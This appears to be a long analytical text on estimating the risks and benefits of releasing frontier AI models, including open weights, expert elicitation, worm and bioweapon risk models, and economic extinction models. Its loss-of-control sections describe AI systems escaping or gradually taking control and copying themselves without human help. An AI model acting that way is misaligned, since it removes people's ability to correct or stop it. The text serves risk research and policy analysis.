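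Developers' policies allow this reasoning. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to competitors' models in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's framework let it relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, as long as this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the rival. European transport regulation also has a comparative rule, as Ziosi and colleagues note. But it requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones, so an operator cannot use it to justify copying a more dangerous competitor.

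The assumption that a second dangerous model would add no loss is also doubtful. It holds for attacks only if attackers know about the first model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both together. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold. The assumption is even weaker for accidents, because the harm from bad medical advice, for example, grows with the number of people who receive it.

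One fix is to keep a running total of risk from a fixed date. A developer would report both the risk its release adds to today's level and the total risk AI has added since, say, 2023. The risk limit would apply to the total. With a limit of 5 in 10,000, the sixth of the ten releases would fail. Chen and Alaga ask only that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

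A ceiling on total risk would be hard to apply. The sixth release might be the most useful of the ten. No company can impose a ceiling on its rivals, so a government or an industry agreement would have to do it. Ziosi and colleagues still list measuring risk across the whole industry as an open problem. The total can fall if defences improve or developers withdraw old models from their services, but nobody can withdraw open-weight models.

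### Greenblatt's argument for tolerating open weights

A release that causes deaths now might save more lives later. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made this argument about open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt compared a world with such models to one in which nobody releases them openly and closed models have good safeguards.

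Greenblatt estimated that the open models would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year, mostly from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID, which by Greenblatt's count killed around 30 million people. In this estimate, the models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths, so reaching 100,000 requires either an increase of about 0.33 percentage points or some pandemics much worse than COVID. Greenblatt called the estimate very uncertain because it depends on how many people with even slight competence would attempt an attack.

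At $1 million to $10 million per life, the loss is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary economic advantages of open weights over a closed release were that large. The case for tolerating open weights therefore depends on their effect on later, more powerful AI. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent and expected perhaps 20 percent of humanity to die from takeover and other AI-related causes. Open weights could reduce that danger by letting safety researchers outside the companies study and retrain the models, and by showing the public what AI can do.

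A year of open weights needs only a tiny reduction in the later risk to prevent as many expected deaths as it causes. Twenty percent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths, and 100,000 is one sixteen-thousandth of that, so cutting the expected share of humanity killed from 20 percent to 19.99875 percent would be enough. But nobody could measure an effect that small, and an equal increase in the later risk would double the 100,000 expected deaths instead of offsetting them. The argument therefore depends on whether open weights make a takeover more or less likely. Greenblatt thought they make it less likely, without trying to justify this fully, and acknowledged that open models also help outsiders speed up general AI progress, which is probably harmful.

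One reply to Greenblatt was that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. If so, developers could provide much of the research benefit by releasing the weights of only small models, after removing biology from their training data. Developers could also give vetted outside safety researchers access to study a model's internals and retrain it. Greenblatt accepted that better access of this kind would make open weights much less valuable. Greenblatt's argument shows that expected deaths alone don't rule out open weights, but it doesn't show that open weights are better than these alternatives.

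Greenblatt did not recommend such releases, which would mean "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. Greenblatt advised only that people mainly worried about a takeover should not campaign against the releases, and thought a company would be acting aggressively if it released such a model without a decision from an impartial and legitimate body. The argument stops applying at higher levels of capability, because Greenblatt expected open weights to become harmful once models could speed up algorithmic progress by about half, or could copy themselves and keep running without human help.

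### An invented release decision

Suppose a company has finished a frontier model and is considering three ways to release it. All the figures in this example are invented, including the probabilities, which a real company would have to estimate. The benefits are to society as a whole, before subtracting any loss from a disaster. Both columns measure what the release adds to a world that already has rival models, open models and ordinary tools, so keeping the model in-house would score zero in each.

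| Invented option | Benefit over one year | Added chance of a disaster that kills a million people | Can the company withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: general release now | $20 billion | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| B: six months of vetted access, then general release | $12 billion | 2 in 100,000 | Yes |
| C: open weights | $26 billion | 1 in 1,000 | No |

Option C adds ten times as much risk as A and fifty times as much as B. Option B brings the smallest benefit because most customers have to wait six months. Its risk is lower than A's because the company can use that time to fix its safeguards while the vetted users repair vulnerable software.

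Counting only one year favours C. Under A or B, the company can shut down its service if it discovers a serious danger, but under C, copies of the model would still be in circulation ten years later. If the added chance of disaster stayed at 1 in 1,000 each year, it would come to about 1 in 100 over the decade. The benefits would also continue, but they would shrink as people moved to better models, while an attacker might still find the old one good enough.

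## Estimating the probability and scale of harm

A risk model breaks a possible disaster into parts that are easier to estimate than the whole. For deliberate misuse, the parts are usually how many people try, how likely each attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt causes.

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage from a success

The marginal risk of a release is the difference between this loss with the new model and without it.

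### The arithmetic of the invented release

In the invented example, people make ten attempts a year to cause a disaster that would kill a million people. Without the new model, each attempt has a 1-in-100,000 chance of success, so the yearly chance of a disaster is about 1 in 10,000. Under option A, general release, the model raises the chance per attempt to 2 in 100,000. The release therefore adds about 10 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 10,000, to the yearly chance of a disaster.

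Safeguards determine how much of the model's help reaches attackers. Suppose that without safeguards the model would add 10 in 100,000 to each attempt's chance of success. This figure applies to option C, because people who download open weights can remove the safeguards. Under option A, the safeguards stop 90 percent of this help, which leaves 1 in 100,000. Option B's six months of vetted access remove four fifths of the remaining help.

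| Invented option | Added chance per attempt | Added chance per year | Expected deaths | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: general release now | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | $1 billion |
| B: vetted access, then general release | 0.2 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 20 | $200 million |
| C: open weights | 10 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $10 billion |

The last column values each death at $10 million, and its figures are very sensitive to how well the safeguards work. If the safeguards stopped 80 percent of the help instead of 90 percent, they would let through twice as much and double the expected loss under option A.

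The table also keeps the number of attempts at ten, although an easier attack may lead more people to try. If open weights doubled the attempts to twenty, the yearly chance of disaster under option C would be 20 × 11/100,000, or 2.2 in 1,000. Subtracting the baseline risk of 1 in 10,000 leaves an added risk of 2.1 in 1,000, more than twice the figure in the table.

### Splitting an attack into steps

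Analysts have seen too few attempts to measure the success rate directly, so they divide an attack into the steps an attacker has to complete. If a hypothetical attack has five steps and attackers have a 1-in-10 chance at each, their chance of completing all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. A model that raises the chance at one step to 2 in 10 doubles the chance of completing all five.

How much AI raises the chance of an attack depends on which step it helps with. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies this to biological attacks and notes that even very good advice may change little while the physical steps remain very hard. Suppose an attacker has a 1-in-2 chance of getting the knowledge right and a 1-in-1,000 chance of completing the physical work. Perfect advice would only raise the total chance from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000, while help that raised the chance of completing the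 physical work to 5 in 1,000 would multiply the total by five. Testing knowledge alone can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, and developers learn more from testing the steps where attackers usually fail.

Multiplying the steps is correct only if each probability assumes that the attacker has completed the earlier steps. Multiplying the averages for all attackers underestimates the risk, because people who are good at one step tend to be good at the others. Suppose 1 percent of the attackers in the invented example are skilled teams with a 1-in-2 chance at every step, and the rest have slightly less than a 1-in-10 chance. The average at each step is still 1 in 10. But the skilled teams complete all the steps about 3 percent of the time, which raises the overall chance to about 32 in 100,000, compared with the 1 in 100,000 that multiplying the averages gives.

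Assuming that safeguards fail independently can also make them look better than they are. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 attacks, multiplying gives a joint failure rate of 1 in 10,000. But if the same attacks defeat both, the true rate is 1 in 100. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* raises a similar problem with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. People who quantify their confidence in a safety case often combine their confidence in each part as if the parts were independent.

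### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Even after splitting an attack into steps, analysts lack data for many of them. They can fill these gaps with expert elicitation, a procedure for getting estimates from specialists in a form that a model can use. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used it to model nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage in dollars. Murray, Quarks and several of their co-authors work at SaferAI, a research organisation that studies AI risk management.

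After estimating these factors for a world without useful AI, the researchers connected them with test results. They ranked the tasks in two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, by difficulty. The experts then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. A developer can use these answers to convert its own model's score into an estimate of risk.

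Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For every factor and level of difficulty, each expert privately gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The group then met online to discuss the answers and the reasons for them. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, led the discussion. The experts then privately gave their final estimates. This is a version of the Delphi method, which lets people learn from one another without having to agree.

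Some answers show why a discussion was necessary. One expert's estimate was a third of the value for a world without AI, which the expert seemed to have ignored. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, as they might if they took the disagreement as a sign that they could be wrong. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, so some were probably much too confident or not confident enough.

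A single risk model can require 50 estimates from each expert in each round, so the nine human experts covered only ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. They also tested Claude on the ransomware model, where its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. Because the estimates are multiplied together, three that are each 70 percent too low give a result about 97 percent too low. In the ransomware model, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the imaginary experts' estimate.

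In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage. Expected damage fell in the other two, which covered espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude attributed the decrease to AI tools getting in skilled attackers' way, but the researchers found that Claude had often given narrower ranges than those in the estimates without AI, which cut off the high values that had raised the average. The decrease is therefore at least partly a product of the method.

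Phishing showed the largest increase, but neither set of tasks tests the ability to deceive people, so that result depends on assuming that skill at hacking tasks indicates skill at writing deceptive emails. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They hope that publishing the numbers will let other experts specify which ones they reject.

They connected the parts of each model in a Bayesian network, a diagram that records which quantities depend on which. If a developer enters a new test score, the network updates every estimate that depends on it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks for setting numerical risk limits on AI-enabled hacking.

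### Carrying the ranges through

Experts give ranges, and using only their best guesses discards the uncertainty those ranges express. Analysts usually account for it with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, records the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show the average and how far the answer could plausibly be from it.

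Suppose the ten attempts and the added chance of 1 in 100,000 in the invented example were only middle estimates. The analyst is 90 percent sure that the number of attempts is between about 3 and 30, and that the added chance is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the two low values gives about 1 in 300,000 per year, and multiplying the two high values gives about 1 in 330. The simulated 90 percent range is narrower, from about 1 in 130,000 to 1 in 780, because both inputs are rarely extreme in the same direction. (These figures assume lognormal distributions, in which a value three times the middle estimate is as likely as one a third of it.)

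The middle result is still 1 in 10,000, but the average is 3.3 in 10,000 because high values can raise the estimate many times over, while low values can reduce it only to zero. Expected loss depends on the average, so an analyst who used the middle estimates would report less than a third of the expected loss.

Analysts also have to combine each expert's own answers before averaging across experts. Suppose one expert expects 2 attempts a year and an added chance of 1 in a million per attempt, while another expects 18 attempts and 19 in a million. Averaging their answers first gives 10 attempts and 10 in a million, which multiply to 100 in a million per year. Multiplying each expert's answers first gives 2 in a million and 342 in a million, which average to 172 in a million per year. For this reason, Murray and colleagues took all the values in each simulated run from a single expert.

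The later steps of the invented example treat 1 in 10,000 as the average after a simulation of this kind.

### The worm model

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) used fewer inputs to study a narrower danger. A worm is a malicious program that spreads from one computer to another by itself, and they looked at worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. They preferred a simple model because extra inputs create more chances for unnoticed errors, especially when data are scarce.

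They sorted attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class they multiplied the chance that its members could launch such a worm within a year by the chance that at least one of them would want to. If the results are p₁ to p₅, then

chance of an attack = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅).

For example, two classes that each have a 20 percent chance of attacking give a 36 percent chance of at least one attack. Adding the two chances to get 40 percent would double-count the cases in which both attack. Halstead and Righetti multiplied the combined probability by damage of $1 billion to $150 billion. They counted only the first major worm in a year because it might lead to better defences or to copycat attacks.

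The formula treats the classes as independent, which is doubtful. The two worst attacks of this kind, WannaCry and NotPetya, came from different states in 2017, but both used hacking tools that had leaked from the US National Security Agency that April. In the example, if the two classes attacked only in the same years, the chance of at least one attack would be 20 percent rather than 36 percent. Assuming independence therefore overstates the chance of any attack in a given year and understates the chance of several.

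To estimate the effect of AI, Halstead and Righetti imagined a test showing that a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could develop an "elite exploit" with AI and three months of full-time work. The report uses this term for code that can remotely take control of widely used software without the user doing anything. The researchers considered developing such an exploit the main obstacle to building a destructive worm. They also assumed that the AI model had open weights and no safeguards.

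In their model, this capability adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first worm. They also asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to directly estimate the overall danger in 2026. The table gives the median answers. The chances in the "without" column are calculated from the increases the researchers report.

| Estimate for 2026 | Without the capability | With it |
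|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm that does at least $10 billion of damage, experts | about 12% | 41% |
| The same chance, superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Total yearly damage from such worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Total yearly damage from such worms, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The groups agree fairly well that the capability would multiply the danger by about three to five, but their estimates of the danger without it are less reliable. Since 2009, only two worms of this kind have done at least $1 billion of damage: WannaCry (about $1 billion) and NotPetya (about $10 billion). That averages less than $1 billion a year, but the median forecasts without the capability are $10 billion and $15 billion, which Halstead and Righetti find implausible.

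Very unlikely outcomes could account for much of the gap. The median expert gave a 0.095 percent chance that worms would do between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026, even without the new capability. That possibility alone adds between $950 million and $9.5 billion to the expected loss. People find it hard to tell a 0.1 percent chance from a 0.01 percent chance, but here the difference changes the expected loss by billions of dollars a year.

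Only eight experts and 13 superforecasters took part in this round of the survey, and the experts were recruited because they were easy to reach. Still, asking participants to estimate both the parts of the formula and the total was a useful check. A direct estimate of the total can include things the formula leaves out, such as more people attacking once an attack has proved profitable. Estimates of the parts show where people disagree. Here, they disagreed mostly about whether states would be willing to attack and how capable mid-level attackers were.

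The survey also covered two alternatives to releasing the weights immediately. In one, the model stayed closed and had safeguards. In the other, selected defenders had an unrestricted version for four months before the weights became public. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought both would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Several doubted that four months was long enough, and some thought the later release of the weights would cancel much of the benefit. Option B in the invented example avoids the second objection because the company still controls the model after its general release.

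AI also helps defenders find flaws, so the added risk from a new capability changes over time. Halstead and Righetti expect it to be greatest in the first two weeks to three months, before users install the fixes. After that, the effect is unclear. A yearly figure doesn't show this pattern, so multiplying it by ten to estimate the risk over a decade would be misleading.

The forecasts were soon out of date. In 2025 the respondents expected AI to reach the imagined capability around 2030. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos produced 181 working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, while an earlier Claude model had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti now say it is hard to rule out that a model like Mythos would meet their standard if someone released it openly without safeguards. They left out worms that can rewrite themselves as they spread. In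 June, Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm* (2026) reported on a worm controlled by an open-weight model that looked for any flaw it could use. Including such worms would require a new risk model, because they might not need an elite exploit.

### Biological attacks

Published estimates for biological attacks are less complete. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* divides the risk into attempts, success and casualties, but gives no values for the number of attempts or the casualties, so it produces no expected loss. Righetti and Halstead have estimated how specific test results would change the risk. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, they ask how much the chance of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist would rise if a test showed a 10 percentage point increase in the share of science undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza.

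Other analysts express probabilities in words. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) examines how more wars outside the great powers could affect catastrophic terrorism, partly by spreading AI capabilities. It rates AI-assisted planning as "likely or probable" to increase both the number of attempts and their chance of success, and rates an increase in the severity of attacks as a "realistic possibility." These phrases, from a scale that British intelligence analysts use, express how likely an increase is but not how large it would be, so nobody can calculate an expected loss from them.

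The historical record gives only a loose upper limit on the probability of harm. If the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack were 14 percent, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 20 years. Twenty years without one is good evidence against a yearly chance much above 14 percent, but too short a period to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000. In the invented example, the choice between open weights and general release depends on that difference.

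### Disasters nobody has listed

A risk model covers only the scenarios its builders thought of. Adding up SaferAI's nine models would leave out any tenth kind of attack, however carefully the experts had estimated the first nine. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes reducing this gap by giving the work to three separate groups.

One group writes detailed scenarios of possible catastrophes, including what causes them and what might have stopped them. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers use the combined results. The process is repeated so that more events are imagined before they happen.

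Suppose the inventors at a company devise two scenarios that have never occurred. The underwriters estimate that the first has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cause $50 billion in damage, and that the second has a 1 in 10,000 chance and would cause $2 trillion. The expected losses are $50 million and $200 million a year, or $250 million together. An analyst who used only past events would have estimated both losses at zero.

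Carpenter and colleagues argue for keeping the people who invent scenarios independent of the underwriters who estimate the risk of each one. Someone who has spent weeks on a scenario may come to find it likely, and someone who has to estimate the risk of every scenario may invent only those that are easy to estimate. Separation can also reduce exaggerated fears, because someone other than the inventor estimates the risk of a frightening scenario.

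Their precedent is the US government's terrorism insurance programme, which requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one exercise, officials described a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta and asked insurers to estimate the property damage, lost business and workers' compensation claims. This is a precedent for only part of the proposal, because the officials asked what a specific attack would cost, not how likely it was. Insurers also know what buildings in Atlanta are worth, whereas underwriters would have few records for estimating either the likelihood or the cost of a new kind of AI disaster.

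The total also depends on how the inventors divide up the possibilities. If they write three versions of the same disaster and the underwriters price each as a separate event, the total will include its risk three times. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method cannot remove the deepest uncertainty. It can reduce the number of unimagined disasters, but nobody can know how many remain.

### Loss of control

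Loss of control means AI systems act against people's wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. It is harder to model than misuse because it has no pre-AI baseline, and there are no past catastrophes from which to estimate how often warning signs lead to disaster.

Researchers also disagree about how loss of control would happen. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as different risks. A system might escape its developer's control within days, or people might hand over decisions to AI for years until they could not take them back. The gradual version has no obvious "attempt" to count and no single moment of success.

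Chin also distinguishes risks that follow a chain of causes from those that involve feedback between many parts of a system. For a chain, the analyst can multiply the probabilities of the steps. If each failure makes the others more likely, as in a financial panic, the analyst needs a model of the whole system, and no one has tested such a model against a real loss of control.

Test results are also harder to use for estimating the risk of loss of control than the risk of misuse. A test can show whether a model is able to help an attacker, and the analyst can assume that some attackers will ask. But to estimate the risk of loss of control, the analyst also has to know how the model would act given a real opportunity, which a test can only imitate.

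Most available estimates are therefore overall judgements. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One group of respondents gave a median 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Another group, asked about the same outcomes resulting from a failure to control AI, gave a median of 10 percent. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so either the wording of the question influenced the answers or the two groups differed.

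*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reports the results of a forecasting tournament that Karger and colleagues ran in 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. These estimates are now mainly of historical interest because the tournament took place before most of the progress that concerns developers today. Greenblatt's estimate of roughly 30 percent for an AI takeover is more recent, but it is one person's judgement.

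Some analysts use wide bands instead of exact probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a scheme by Wisakanto and colleagues with ten levels of risk, based on likelihood bands that each cover orders of magnitude. Bands better reflect how little anyone knows, but a band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would put options A and C of the invented example in the same category.

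The surveys and Greenblatt's estimate concern AI as a whole, including models that other companies will build years from now, so none of these figures measures the marginal risk of a single release. A developer cannot attribute the whole 5 or 30 percent to its next release or assume that its share is zero. To find that share, it would have to estimate how the release changes the total risk. For example, the release could raise the risk by speeding up rivals or lower it by giving safety researchers a better model to study, but nobody has measured either effect.

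## Weighing the benefits of release against the risk

To decide whether to release a model, an analyst has to weigh the expected loss against the benefits of release. A new model can benefit its users, raise economic output, improve health and help people defend against other dangers. Most of this value doesn't appear in the developer's accounts, so the analyst has to estimate it from other sources.

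### Measuring the benefits

Consumer surplus is the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it. Sales figures reveal little of this surplus for chatbots, which many people use for free. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated it by asking Americans whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for money. Each person saw one randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The share who refused at each price forms a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value of a month's access.

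In March 2026 that average was $124.50. For all adult users in the United States, this comes to

$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion a year.

The same method gave a surplus of $116 billion for July 2025. Nguyen's online update to the study puts it at $183 billion for July 2026. The average value per user has fallen slightly since March, so all the growth since then came from new users.

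A minority of users account for most of the total. The median user would have given up AI for about $11 a month, and if every user valued it at that amount, the surplus would be only about $16 billion. But 12 percent refused even $500, so the true average could be higher than $124.50. The offers were hypothetical, and people tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

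The bigger problem for a release decision is that $172 billion is the value of having any AI tools at all, not the value of the improvement from one release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which suggests that people could switch without losing much. In the invented example, option A brings $20 billion in a year. If it all went to American users, the new model would have to be worth about $14.50 a month more to each of them than the existing tools. That is over half of the rise in average value between July 2025 and March 2026, so the $20 billion is plausible only if businesses and people in other countries benefit too.

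Forecasts of economic growth vary even more. In a talk at Ivey Business School, Avinash Collis compared estimates of how much AI will add to yearly productivity growth. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects at most 0.07 percentage points, Tyler Cowen 0.5 and Goldman Sachs 1.5. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that AI will make US output 1.5 percent higher by 2035 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075, but warns that little data exists on AI's early effects. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, 1.5 percent is about $450 billion a year. Nearly half of the users in the survey use AI for work, so simply adding this figure to consumer surplus would count some of the benefit twice.

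Analysts can easily include health benefits in the calculation if they can count the deaths a model prevents. At $10 million per life, preventing 300 deaths is worth $3 billion. But experiments often measure other outcomes. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment that gave randomly selected patients access to a chatbot. Their doctors prescribed less of the medication under study, and the drop was largest among doctors who had prescribed the most. The patients were also less satisfied and less inclined to follow medical advice. The researchers did not try to judge whether the patients were better off overall, so analysts have no estimate of lives saved to include in the calculation.

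If a model helps reduce other dangers, the benefit is the expected loss it prevents. For example, if cyberattacks cause an expected loss of $20 billion a year and a new model helps defenders cut that by 5 percent, the benefit is $1 billion a year. The analyst can record this as a benefit or subtract it from the release's marginal risk, but doing both would count it twice. A model can also increase other dangers. Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that AI able to design vaccines might also design pathogens.

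### Revenue and social benefit

Suppose a service is worth $50 a month to a user who pays $20 for it, and the developer spends $12 to provide it. The user gains $30 and the developer gains $8, so society gains $38. The $20 is only a transfer from the user to the developer.

Revenue from AI can be far below its social benefit. *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) estimated the US consumer surplus at $97 billion in 2024, compared with about $7 billion in US revenue for four large developers. For 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate of $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue, excluding sales to businesses. They also cite William Nordhaus's finding that innovators kept about 3 percent of the gains from major technologies in the late twentieth century.

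A developer also bears only part of the loss from a disaster, because it cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose the company in the invented example is worth $100 billion and keeps 10 percent of the benefits. A disaster that kills a million people is a loss of $10 trillion to society, but at most $100 billion to the company. General release earns the company $2 billion minus an expected loss of $10 million. Open weights earn it $2.6 billion minus $100 million, so it would choose open weights. In practice, a company earns less from weights it gives away, which might lead it back to general release, but it would do so to protect its sales and not because open weights carry a $10 billion expected loss to society.

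### Net benefits in the invented example

The next table subtracts the expected losses from the benefits to society.

| Invented option | Benefit | Expected loss | Net benefit | Net benefit if all risks are ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: general release now | $20 billion | $1 billion | $19 billion | $10 billion |
| B: vetted access, then general release | $12 billion | $0.2 billion | $11.8 billion | $10 billion |
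| C: open weights | $26 billion | $10 billion | $16 billion | −$74 billion |

Option A is best on the original estimates. To find where B catches up, multiply every risk by k and set the two net benefits equal:

20 − k = 12 − 0.2k, so k = 10.

This break-even point makes the decision easier because option A is better than B whether A's added chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 5,000. The company only has to judge whether the chance could be as high as 1 in 1,000. Errors in the other inputs count toward the same factor of ten. For example, B would also be about as good as A if the chance were three times higher than estimated and the disaster killed 3.3 million people instead of one million.

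A factor of ten is a narrow margin for estimates like these. In the previous section, overlooking a few skilled teams of attackers made the risk look 32 times smaller than it was. A company that finds such an error plausible should investigate it before choosing A. If the error affects only option A, for example because its safeguards are weaker than expected, B becomes as good as A when A's risk is 8.2 times the estimate.

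The choice between A and C is closer. Open weights are the better choice if all the risks are less than two thirds of the estimates. But these totals cover only one year, which favours C. If the risks are more than 60 times the estimates, even option B loses money for society, and the company should keep the model in-house.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Multiplying deaths by $10 million is too crude a way to value the loss from extinction. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones instead compares the value of life with what people consume, and lets that value change as they grow richer.

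An imaginary planner who cares about everyone's welfare decides how many years, T, to run a powerful AI. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at rate g, but each year the AI has a chance δ of ending humanity.

consumption after T years: c = c₀ × e^(gT)

chance that humanity survives: S = e^(−δT)

For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that survivors then consume c every year. If u(c) is the welfare a person gets from a year at that level, and death counts as zero, the planner chooses T to maximize e^(−δT) × u(c). Population size and the discount rate only scale the whole expression, so they don't affect the best choice of T.

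Running the AI slightly longer costs welfare at the rate δ × u(c), because everyone might die. It also raises consumption by g × c. Each extra unit of consumption adds u′(c) to welfare, so the gain is g × c × u′(c). The planner should continue until the cost equals the gain:

δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c)

Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) gives the rule

v(c) = u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)) = g ÷ δ.

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an American with 40 years left and a $10 million value of life, each year is worth $250,000, about six times average annual consumption of $40,000. So v(c) is about 6 today.

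If the AI delivers 10 percent growth with a 1 percent yearly risk, g ÷ δ is 10, and the planner runs the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption. At a 2 percent risk, g ÷ δ is 5, and the planner never starts, because a year of life is already worth six years' consumption. The break-even is a yearly risk of 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 percent.

### Why curvature matters so much

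How long v(c) takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. With γ = 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. Setting today's consumption to 1 gives v(c) = 6 + ln c. Reaching 10 requires ln c = 4, so consumption must grow about 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10 percent annual growth, with a total extinction risk of 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. By comparison, US output per person only doubled over the past 40 years, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

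With γ = 2, welfare is 7 − 1/c and v(c) = 7c − 1, so v(c) reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 percent higher than today.

| Curvature γ | Growth in consumption before stopping | Years of AI | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57-fold | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27-fold | 2.4 | 2% |

All three rows assume a yearly risk of 1 percent. At 2 percent, the planner refuses to start the AI in every case.

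The results differ because welfare has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ = 2, welfare is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Infinite wealth would add one sixth to the value of being alive, while extinction would take away all of it. Log utility has no ceiling, so enough growth can make up for almost any risk short of certain extinction.

Most estimates of curvature that economists use are above 1, and Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic. But these estimates come from ordinary decisions about saving and risk. Nobody has observed people choosing between extinction and a 55-fold rise in income, and Growiec and Prettner call applying the standard formula to such a choice "uncharted territory".

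### Longer lives

Jones also built a fuller model, in which the AI carries a one-time extinction risk at launch and the economy grows at 2 percent without the AI. The planner uses the AI only if the risk is below a cutoff. The table shows how the cutoff changes if AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Curvature γ | Cutoff with 10% growth | Cutoff with 10% growth and half the death rate |
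|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk much less than longer lives would. With γ = 2, it raises the cutoff from 4.9 to only 7.1 percent, because yearly welfare has a ceiling. Extra years of life add welfare despite that ceiling. The planner discounts the future by 1 percent a year for impatience and another 1 percent for mortality. Halving mortality cuts the total from 2 to 1.5 percent, which makes the same yearly welfare worth a third more over a lifetime. That alone would justify a 25 percent chance of losing everything.

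This result depends on AI halving deaths across the whole population, a much larger effect than a fall in prescriptions. If an AI would make people rich without making them live longer, the cutoffs in the middle column apply.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives longer lives even more weight. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would give them 1,400 by holding everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

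(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x is below about 97 percent.

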